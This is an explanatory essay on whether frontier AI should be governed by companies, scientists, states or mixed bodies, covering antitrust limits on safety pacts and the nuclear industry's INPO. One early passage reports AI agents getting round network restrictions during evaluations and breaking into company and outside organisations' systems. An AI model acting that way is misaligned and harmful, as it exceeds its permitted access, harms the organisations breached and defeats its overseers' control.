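# Whether AI should be governed by scientists and industry or by states

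## What governing AI involves and who could do it

Governing AI means setting rules for the people and companies that build it, checking whether they comply, and enforcing the rules when they don't. Companies could govern themselves, researchers could regulate their own field, states could pass and enforce laws, or several of these groups could share the work.

By mid-July 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies had published different proposals for governing AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for rules modelled on those of the US aviation regulator, with government power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would supervise. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international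 forum and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example to follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). All three wanted outsiders to examine the most capable models before release, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out. They disagreed on whether government alone should have the final say.

### The five tasks

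"Governing" covers at least five tasks, and the disagreement is easier to follow once they are apart.

- Deciding how much risk is acceptable. This is a judgement about values. A test can estimate the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, but no test result settles how large a chance the public should bear.
- Writing technical standards, which turn that judgement into things a tester can measure.
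- Testing particular models and companies against the standards.
- Enforcing, which means making a developer comply by a fine, a blocked release or the withdrawal of a product.
- Investigating failures, to find out what went wrong and whether the rules need to change.

Scholars of regulation use similar lists. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) lists rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. It includes the choice of acceptable risk in rule making. For AI it helps to keep that choice separate, because knowing best how to measure a danger does not give people the right to decide how much of it others must live with.

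Investigating incidents is also a separate part of governing AI, as an episode from 2026 shows. Between May and July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The companies found these facts on their own machines and to their own timetable. In September a scientific panel established by the UN General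 Assembly drew a wider lesson, warning in a brief on the OpenAI case that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

Different parties can do different tasks. Amodei would give government the power to block a release, but would let either a public agency or private organisations do the testing, provided that government authorises and inspects the private ones. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also divide the funding. They want only non-industry money to pay for the specifications that define "safe", industry money to pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest to carry out evaluations.

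A choice between "scientists and industry" and "states" therefore leaves out many mixtures. If each of the five tasks goes to companies, researchers or states, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible arrangements, even before any two parties share a task. Dividing the tasks also creates a risk that nobody will coordinate them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this is true of AI today: companies build systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, and governments can regulate within their borders, but no structure connects the ability to check AI systems with the authority to stop them.

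### Four arrangements and their borders

*Industry self-regulation* exists when companies in one industry set, monitor and enforce rules for themselves, with no legal duty to do so. Rules that one company sets only for itself are a private company policy. An example is the draft code of conduct that Microsoft's AI division published in September 2026, under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. The code covers only one firm's products, the firm can rewrite it, and rivals have no standing to complain. It would become industry self-regulation if several companies adopted common rules and a way to enforce them on one another.

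Sources differ on whether self-regulation can include checks by outside bodies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) groups voluntary self-regulation with third-party certification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models while they are running, defines self-regulation more narrowly, as a system in which providers set the standards and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. Under this definition, a consortium that brings in accredited laboratories or independent auditors is no longer regulating itself. The study rates self-regulation the weakest of four scenarios, largely because companies that write their own standards cannot also independently vouch for them. It acknowledges that this rating follows partly from its definition. In the ordinary sense, a consortium that voluntarily hires auditors still regulates itself, since no law obliges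 it to keep them.

*Scientific self-governance* is the restraint and policing of research by researchers in the same field, through norms, moratoria and peer pressure. The usual penalty is a loss of standing among colleagues. In AI it is hard to separate from governance by industry, because so many of the experts work at companies and the same person can take part in both. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". He was acting as a scientist putting pressure on his field, while a colleague who stays and applies the company's release policy is acting for the company.

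*State regulation* consists of binding rules that public authorities make and that agencies and courts enforce. Government involvement alone is not regulation. When a developer voluntarily gives a model to an official laboratory for testing, for example, the state is providing a service.

*Co-governance* covers arrangements in which private or scientific bodies do part of the governing and a state supervises them, relies on them or gives their rules legal force. Advice alone does not count, since nearly every regulator takes advice from the industry it oversees. The leading example in the AI debate is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), and the SRO usually cited is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, identifies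 the main features of such a body as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what it does. Unlike a trade association, which a company can leave, it makes rules that bind its members by law. In June 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a looser arrangement, a common framework for setting standards in which companies and states would share some oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the governments to accept, provided that they and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

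Promises that companies make under threat of law are hard to classify as governance by industry or by states. When seven companies gave the White House safety commitments in 2023, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also mentioned an executive order in preparation and a plan to seek legislation. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

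A third case is closer to state regulation. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). No rule required OpenAI to agree, but the government had just shown what it could do to a company. Abbott and Snidal observe that outside pressure can make a formally voluntary norm mandatory in practice. Without the threat of government action, the 2023 and September 2026 promises would still stand, though perhaps in weaker form, but OpenAI would have had little reason to restrict GPT-5.6 in that way.

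In their typical forms, the four arrangements hand out the five tasks as follows.

| Task | Industry self-regulation | Scientific self-governance | State regulation | Co-governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Member companies, by agreement | Researchers, through debate and shared norms | Legislators, or an agency under a statute | The state sets the limits; a private body works within them |
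| Writing technical standards | A consortium or trade association | Scientific societies, journals and expert meetings | Agency staff | A private body drafts; an agency approves or amends |
| Testing | Companies, or auditors they choose | Peer review and replication | Government laboratories and inspectors | Private testers that the state authorises and inspects |
| Enforcing | Publicity, contract, expulsion | Loss of standing, refusal to publish or collaborate | Fines, bans and court orders | The private body first, with the agency in reserve |
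| Investigating failures | The company concerned, perhaps sharing results with members | Independent researchers, with whatever access they can get | Officials with legal power to demand evidence | The private body, with the agency able to take over |

Real regimes often combine columns or move between them. *Frontier AI Regulation* set out government options ranging from encouraging voluntary certification, to giving regulators the power to penalise, to requiring a licence to develop or deploy a model. It argued that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for the most capable models but would be a useful start, because voluntary schemes produce assessors and working methods that a stricter regime can use later.

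### Frontier models and the firms that make them

These proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, whose makers are called frontier developers. The term "frontier" has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) found that some definitions rest on capability relative to the best existing models, others add a capacity for severe harm, and others count the computing power used in training. Some people dismiss the word as hype.

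*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under either definition, a model can stop being frontier without changing, because newer models overtake it.

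A regulator needs a firmer threshold. Thomas would begin with any developer that maintains a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market passed that threshold in July 2026. The count is easy to state, but it measures the scale of training, and a model's ability can grow in other ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that developers now gain more than they used to from reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) and from extra computing power while a model works on an answer. A model below the threshold may therefore be more dangerous than one above it. Hassabis would use regularly updated benchmarks instead of a compute count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible measures, including development cost and the number of commercial users.

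Setting the threshold is a political choice as well as a technical one. In a self-regulatory organization (SRO), the threshold determines who bears the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules, so Thomas would have the supervising agency, not the existing members, set it.

The dispute centres on a few firms partly because the dangers that most alarm governments appeared first in their models. Amodei regards the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI now has strategic consequences for whole nations. Another reason is that few organisations can spend as much as these firms do. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote an estimate that Anthropic alone entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. A rule aimed at organisations that can spend on that scale does not affect most startups and universities.

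The small number of main AI companies makes governing them easier in some ways, since a president can meet their heads together and inspectors have few sites to visit. But that closeness also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. According to Axios, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle a complicated certification process. Critics fear that rules will entrench these companies.

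### Six tests

An arrangement for governing AI can suit one task and fail at another, so comparing arrangements requires common tests. The six main ones in this debate are knowledge, speed, incentives, power to enforce, reach across borders, and the right to decide for others. They overlap with the four competencies that Abbott and Snidal consider necessary for effective regulation, which are expertise, operational capacity, independence and representativeness. After studying schemes on labour rights, human rights and the environment, Abbott and Snidal concluded that no single kind of actor has all four when business crosses borders, but that developed states have most of them at home. Much of the argument is about whether this is also true for AI, where companies employ so many of the experts.

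Knowledge depends on access as well as skill. An expert who cannot see a model before release, or the versions a company keeps for internal use, can judge only what the company chooses to show. Nguyen and colleagues report that companies grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements. They also say the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, which limits what the companies themselves can know.

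Speed matters because rules can go out of date before they take effect. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses". Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long they take to build alongside how long anyone takes to check. A private body can usually change its rules, including by weakening them, faster than a legislature can.

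Safety rules give companies different incentives from ordinary technical standards. When companies agree on a file format, each gains more from joining as others join. Abbott and Snidal contrast such coordination problems with the prisoner's dilemma, in which every party does better if all show restraint but each is tempted to defect. Suppose that a company loses 3 by holding back a risky model, and that each act of restraint is worth 1 to each of four rivals because it lowers the chance of a disaster they would all suffer. If all four hold back, each gains 4 − 3 = 1. A company that releases its model while the other three hold back gains 3 and loses nothing. All four face the same temptation, and if all release their models, each gets 0. States have awkward incentives too, since a government may depend on the companies it regulates for its own operations and for tax revenue.

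Without the power to enforce an order to stop, a body governing AI can only issue warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the authority to stop as unproven until it has been used or tested. This standard applies to a company's safety board as much as to a ministry.

Every candidate for governing AI would find it hard to do so across borders. A national law applies only within the state's territory, and a company's promise covers its own products abroad but does not bind foreign competitors. Inspection is also difficult in practice. According to SiliconANGLE, inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens when a developer trains a model in a data centre. One response is to combine several institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes national regulation, an international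 agency, a treaty on advanced chips and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

Deciding for others requires legitimacy, which competence does not confer. A disaster would also affect people who neither build nor buy frontier models. An elected government, unlike a company or scientific society, can claim to speak for its own citizens, but not for those of other countries. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards, however good its tests are.

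## The case for leaving AI governance to the companies that build it

The argument for letting companies govern AI has four premises: companies know most about their own systems, they can change rules faster than legislatures can, they operate across borders, and they have their own reasons to prevent harm. *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), the text of a 2018 talk, is an early statement of all four. Leung argued that states were ill-equipped for the formative years of a fast-moving and uncertain technology, and that private AI laboratories should take the lead. Leung granted that only states can pass laws, that states have an explicit mandate to provide public goods, and that independent groups would often be better than companies at checking compliance.

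Later writers have proposed different versions of the idea. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *The Case for Private AI Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that companies should set their own policies and customers should choose among them. In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo prefer common standards, which are detailed specifications that academics, engineers and civil-society groups help write and companies adopt voluntarily. They compare this system with government as it actually works, and say that any arrangement would look bad beside an ideal regulator.

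### What companies know

A frontier developer can study a model before the public sees it, and it employs the people who built it. Leung argued that this access lets companies see before anyone else where the technology may go and design rules that fit. Governments would find it hard to hire enough experts to catch up. Mueller and Yoo cite pay of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI, and add that a few generalists could not cover uses as different as medical diagnosis and driving.

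The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more general form of the argument in 1945, against central planning. Much of the knowledge an economy needs, he wrote, concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. No planner can gather such facts before they change, and many never reach official statistics. Prices coordinate decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to learn why. This "knowledge problem" is a reason to leave decisions with the people who hold the relevant facts.

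Mueller and Yoo make a similar case for competing standards. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but users chose Wi-Fi, which had better range and speed. Governments have picked badly, as US officials did in the 1990s when they promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given police access to encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, a researcher published evidence of serious flaws in it, and the government gave it up within a few years.

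Hayek's argument applies better to the many hospitals, banks and carmakers that use AI than to the companies that make frontier models. Facts about an unreleased frontier model are held by a few companies rather than scattered among millions of people, and an inspector with legal powers could demand the test results and training records that contain them. Prices also carry little information about harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers.

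A state can therefore make up for knowing less than the companies by hiring experts or by requiring companies to share what they know. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that California, New York and Illinois already make developers publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. The article still argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to tell it. Mueller and Yoo doubt that agencies will ever match the private sector's technical knowledge, but an agency only needs enough skill to ask for the right tests and recognise a bad answer.

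Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that companies can also abuse their superior knowledge. A large company can steer a standard towards a design that raises its smaller rivals' costs, and the other participants may not notice. They reply that public regulators have the same weakness, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They also expect chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers to check one another, because their interests differ. These checks may work for AI standards in general, but they give less protection where a standard concerns only frontier developers, all of which would save money if the tests were easy to pass.

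Companies' knowledge has limits, too. In the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand their own agents' unauthorised traffic, although they knew more than any government did at the time. This counts against the view of Mueller and Yoo, who find it hard to imagine that developers could be surprised by advances they made themselves.

### How fast companies can change the rules

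David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma for anyone trying to control a new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls modern AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma. Leung described two mistakes governments tend to make as a result, clamping down early out of fear or doing too little too late.

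Companies might escape the dilemma by revising their rules as they learn. Frazier points out that Google does not have to publish a draft rule and wait for public comments before changing a policy. It can also test a safeguard on a huge number of people and measure the results. Even a small startup, Frazier says, may have more users than Wyoming has residents. States often lack good ways to review whether their laws worked, and leave failed ones in force.

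Mueller and Yoo give two reasons for delay in government. Consultations, impact analyses and reviews between agencies can take years, and an amendment may have to go through them all again. Officials also usually hear about a technical advance well after the people who made it.

The European Union's AI Act suffered from both. Officials spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would serve a particular use. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. California's legislature chose a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Within months, a Chinese developer released DeepSeek R1, which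 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training computation, although analysts dispute the estimates of its cost. Several commentators said the California threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

These cases show that detailed rules written into a statute go out of date. They are weaker evidence against a statute that sets a duty and lets an agency update the numbers. Both measures allowed for amendment, but Mueller and Yoo expect the formal process to be slow.

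Speed also helps only if the rules are binding, since a company can loosen a policy as quickly as it tightened it. Amodei agrees that governments move slowly, and in his June 2026 essay he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He still wants government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

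Mueller and Yoo reply that voluntary standards have more force than they seem to. Companies know that weak standards may provoke regulation. Laws on discrimination, negligence and defective products already apply to them, and a court may treat compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that a company took reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, can act against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard.

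All of these pressures come from the state, so the reply supports a division of labour more than private rule. Courts also mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is little help against a catastrophe. The threat of regulation may also diminish as industries adopt effective rules of their own, as the law professor Aram Gavoor observes in a quote in a June 2026 City Journal article that favours self-regulation. If companies were strict because they feared the state, they then have less reason to stay strict.

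Private bodies also face the Collingridge dilemma. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization, backed by many governments, planned a complete architecture for computer networks in advance. The design was too complicated and lost to protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members wanted to see working software before they approved anything. Mueller and Yoo conclude from this that premature standards can give an illusion of safety. Waiting for proven methods is reasonable when the risk is a clumsy network, but if a model might help someone make a pathogen, the public bears the risk while the engineers learn. Private rule-making doesn't solve the later half of the dilemma either, since a company that earns most of its revenue from a product has the most to lose by changing it.

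### Reach across borders

On scale, Leung argued that large companies already have customers, suppliers and staff around the world. Mueller and Yoo think common standards would go further than one company's policy, because they would spare companies from building a different system for each country and would pass good practice to places with few experts of their own. They accept that a treaty setting uniform laws might harmonise rules more thoroughly than private standards, but they doubt governments will agree on one, since major powers have repeatedly failed to agree on privacy and data flows.

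The Regulatory Review essay also argues that if one American state's law in effect controls what a developer does everywhere, people in the other 49 states must live under rules made by officials they cannot vote out. Frazier thinks private rules avoid this problem because unhappy customers can go elsewhere. But leaving a company does not protect people from what others do with its products, such as using a chatbot to help make a disease that could kill people who have never used one.

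Safety standards may also spread less easily than file formats or internet protocols did, because a model that doesn't meet them still works. Mueller and Yoo accept that AI depends much less on global uniformity than the internet does, and that some standards will cost companies money without an immediate return.

Industry self-governance is limited in practice because not every developer takes part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum and share some safety information through it. According to an article in Just Security, neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs. Foreign developers can also decline to join.

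National rivalry can affect private bodies too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that when a Huawei candidate stood for a leadership post in a mobile-phone standards organisation, representatives of other Chinese companies were supposed to bring back proof of how they had voted. Mueller and Yoo believe this problem would be worse in an organisation under governments' formal control. They would give governments an advisory seat, so that officials could object openly without deciding the outcome.

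### Companies' reasons to prevent harm

These advantages matter only if companies want to use them well. Leung assumed only that companies pursue profit, and gave several reasons why this can lead them to act safely. A company that ignores a danger may bring costly regulation on itself. It may also lose customers and staff, as Google, Amazon and Microsoft learned when their employees and the public objected to some of their AI work. Companies also need functioning markets and stable societies to earn anything.

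Leung's best example came from biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order began voluntarily screening customers' orders for signs of malicious use a couple of years before screening became official US policy. This shows that an industry can act before the state does, but not that every company will, and a customer refused by one supplier can look for another that does not check. In answer to a question, Leung said that some companies "really just don't" care about such matters and can get away with it.

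Frazier relies more on customers, who can reward companies with good policies. Frazier admits that this requires a healthy market with many competitors. The market for frontier models has few. Frazier also concedes that a company might hide a safeguard that worked well for the public but was bad for business. To address this, Frazier proposes a regulatory sandbox, in which a government relaxes some penalties for companies that share more information with it.

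Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, lists several reasons why frontier developers may take too little care. They could cause more damage than they could pay for, and they are racing for market share. Safety research is expensive, and rivals benefit from the results without paying for them. An accident on the scale of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that prevents one gets only part of the benefit. Trout also finds that founders of young companies are often overconfident.

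In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, appealed to the conscience of AI laboratories, asking them to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none of them could be confident the others would follow.

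That explanation covers only some of the ways self-interest can fail. To distinguish them, suppose an industry has five firms, and each must decide whether to take two precautions.

- *Incident reporting* means telling the other firms about security failures. It costs a firm 4 and cuts the expected losses of all five firms, including its own, by 2 each.
- *Pathogen safeguards* make it harder for customers to misuse a model to create a disease. They cost a firm 12 and cut each of the five firms' expected losses by 2. They also spare people outside the industry an expected loss of 15.

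| Illustrative result | Incident reporting | Pathogen safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One firm acts alone: its gain | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 12 = −10 |
| All five act: each firm's gain | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| A firm abstains while the other four act: its gain | 8 | 8 |
| Society's gain for each firm that acts | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 + 15 − 12 = 13 |

Incident reporting is another prisoner's dilemma. A firm gains 6 if all five firms report, but 8 if it alone keeps quiet. An industry body can solve this by fining silent firms 3, which reduces the gain from keeping quiet to 5, so all five report. Each firm would vote for the fine in advance. American nuclear operators created a body to inspect one another's plants for similar reasons.

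Pathogen safeguards are different because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Even if the five firms trusted one another completely, they would agree not to adopt the safeguards, because each would lose 2 by doing so. Society would be better off by 13 for every firm that adopted them. Better communication within the industry cannot change that decision, because the people who would gain most have no vote in it.

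The law can change these sums. If each firm had to compensate outsiders in full for the harm its own models caused, pathogen safeguards would save it another 15, and it would gain 2 + 15 − 12 = 5 by acting alone. But if the firm would go bankrupt after paying a third of the damages, it would count only 5 of the 15. It would then lose 5 by acting alone but gain 3 if all five firms acted. The industry would have a coordination problem, which it could solve with fines.

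Leung's premise is therefore strongest for dangers that hurt the developers themselves, such as theft of their models or break-ins by their own agents, and weaker for dangers that fall mainly on other people. A company would lose if markets and governments collapsed, but its loss would be a small share of the total.

### Antitrust limits on safety agreements

An industry body that fines its members for competing too hard may also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements among competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal *per se*, and Felstead warns that a court could see a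 joint pause in AI development as such an agreement.

A safety defence might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and a court could not decide otherwise for one profession. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction, but companies cannot count on it.

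The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the antitrust risk is low, but so is the chance that all of them will. A formal agreement is more likely to hold but also more likely to be illegal. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's product. The core difficulty, according to Felstead, is that the commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective are also good evidence that competitors made an agreement.

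Less drastic cooperation carries less legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, discusses joint testing, shared research and incident reports as well as pauses, and thinks much of this would survive a legal challenge. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also says that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But fear of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation, since a defendant that loses a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suspects that legal caution may have been a reason.

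Existing law partly protects companies that collaborate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, though Just Security warns that the answer often takes months. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

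In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a narrow antitrust exemption (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). It would let companies share information about threats such as theft of their models and distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its answers. According to the office's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, boycotts and coordination on other subjects would remain illegal. In the five-firm example, the bill would help with incident reporting but do little for a joint decision to hold back a profitable model.

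The legal problem became real in September 2026, when Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for antitrust permission to coordinate it. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Then Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

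On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their complaint cites only public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They say a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). The case may depend on whether the companies worked together on safety or agreed to slow down.

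Officials were unsympathetic to the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Trump administration later described the companies' bid as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the bid a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

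In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption, but many thought that agencies should explain what the law allows. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to keep the models safe.

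Regulation would also remove most of the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, companies that stopped would be complying with the law, not conspiring. Without such a statute, American developers that want to bind one another to a pause must get an exemption or risk a lawsuit. An industry may therefore need the state's help even with coordination problems it could otherwise solve itself.

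## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each began to regulate themselves after a disaster at one company damaged its whole industry's reputation. The nuclear programme is well regarded, but its effects are hard to measure because every operator joined. Most chemical firms did not join the chemical programme, so researchers could compare members with non-members, and they found that members mostly did no better.

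### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor's core. *Three Mile Island Accident*, by the industry's World Nuclear Association, says the gas that escaped gave local residents no dose above background levels. But the accident destroyed the reactor and led to billions of dollars in losses, cleanup and litigation. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980 every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

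Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), describes the nuclear industry before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident as fragmented, with each utility behaving like an "independent barony". Afterwards, the utilities saw badly run plants as a threat to them all, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power.

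INPO's main tool is the plant inspection. Around 2010, when the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing its report and reviewing it with INPO's president. On site, it watched operators work through simulator exercises and examined maintenance, engineering and training. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only to tick boxes. The plant had to respond with a plan for fixing each problem the team found.

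INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a conference each November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner during the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

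The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that covers damage, decontamination and lost power at its members' own plants, charged less for sites with top grades. It could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and would probably have put its coverage at risk. Every American nuclear operator has kept its membership continuously, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

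From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO thought the owner's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. The NRC, the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Pressure from other utilities helped to remove the managers, but it had not been enough to fix the plant before the government shut it.

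### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors did become more reliable after Three Mile Island. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned outages at 47 plants. Most such outages begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that puts heavy stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. From 5,349 periods of operation, the researchers estimated the hazard rate, the risk at any moment that a running plant will have an unplanned outage. Their model has the form

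h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × exp(a + bx),

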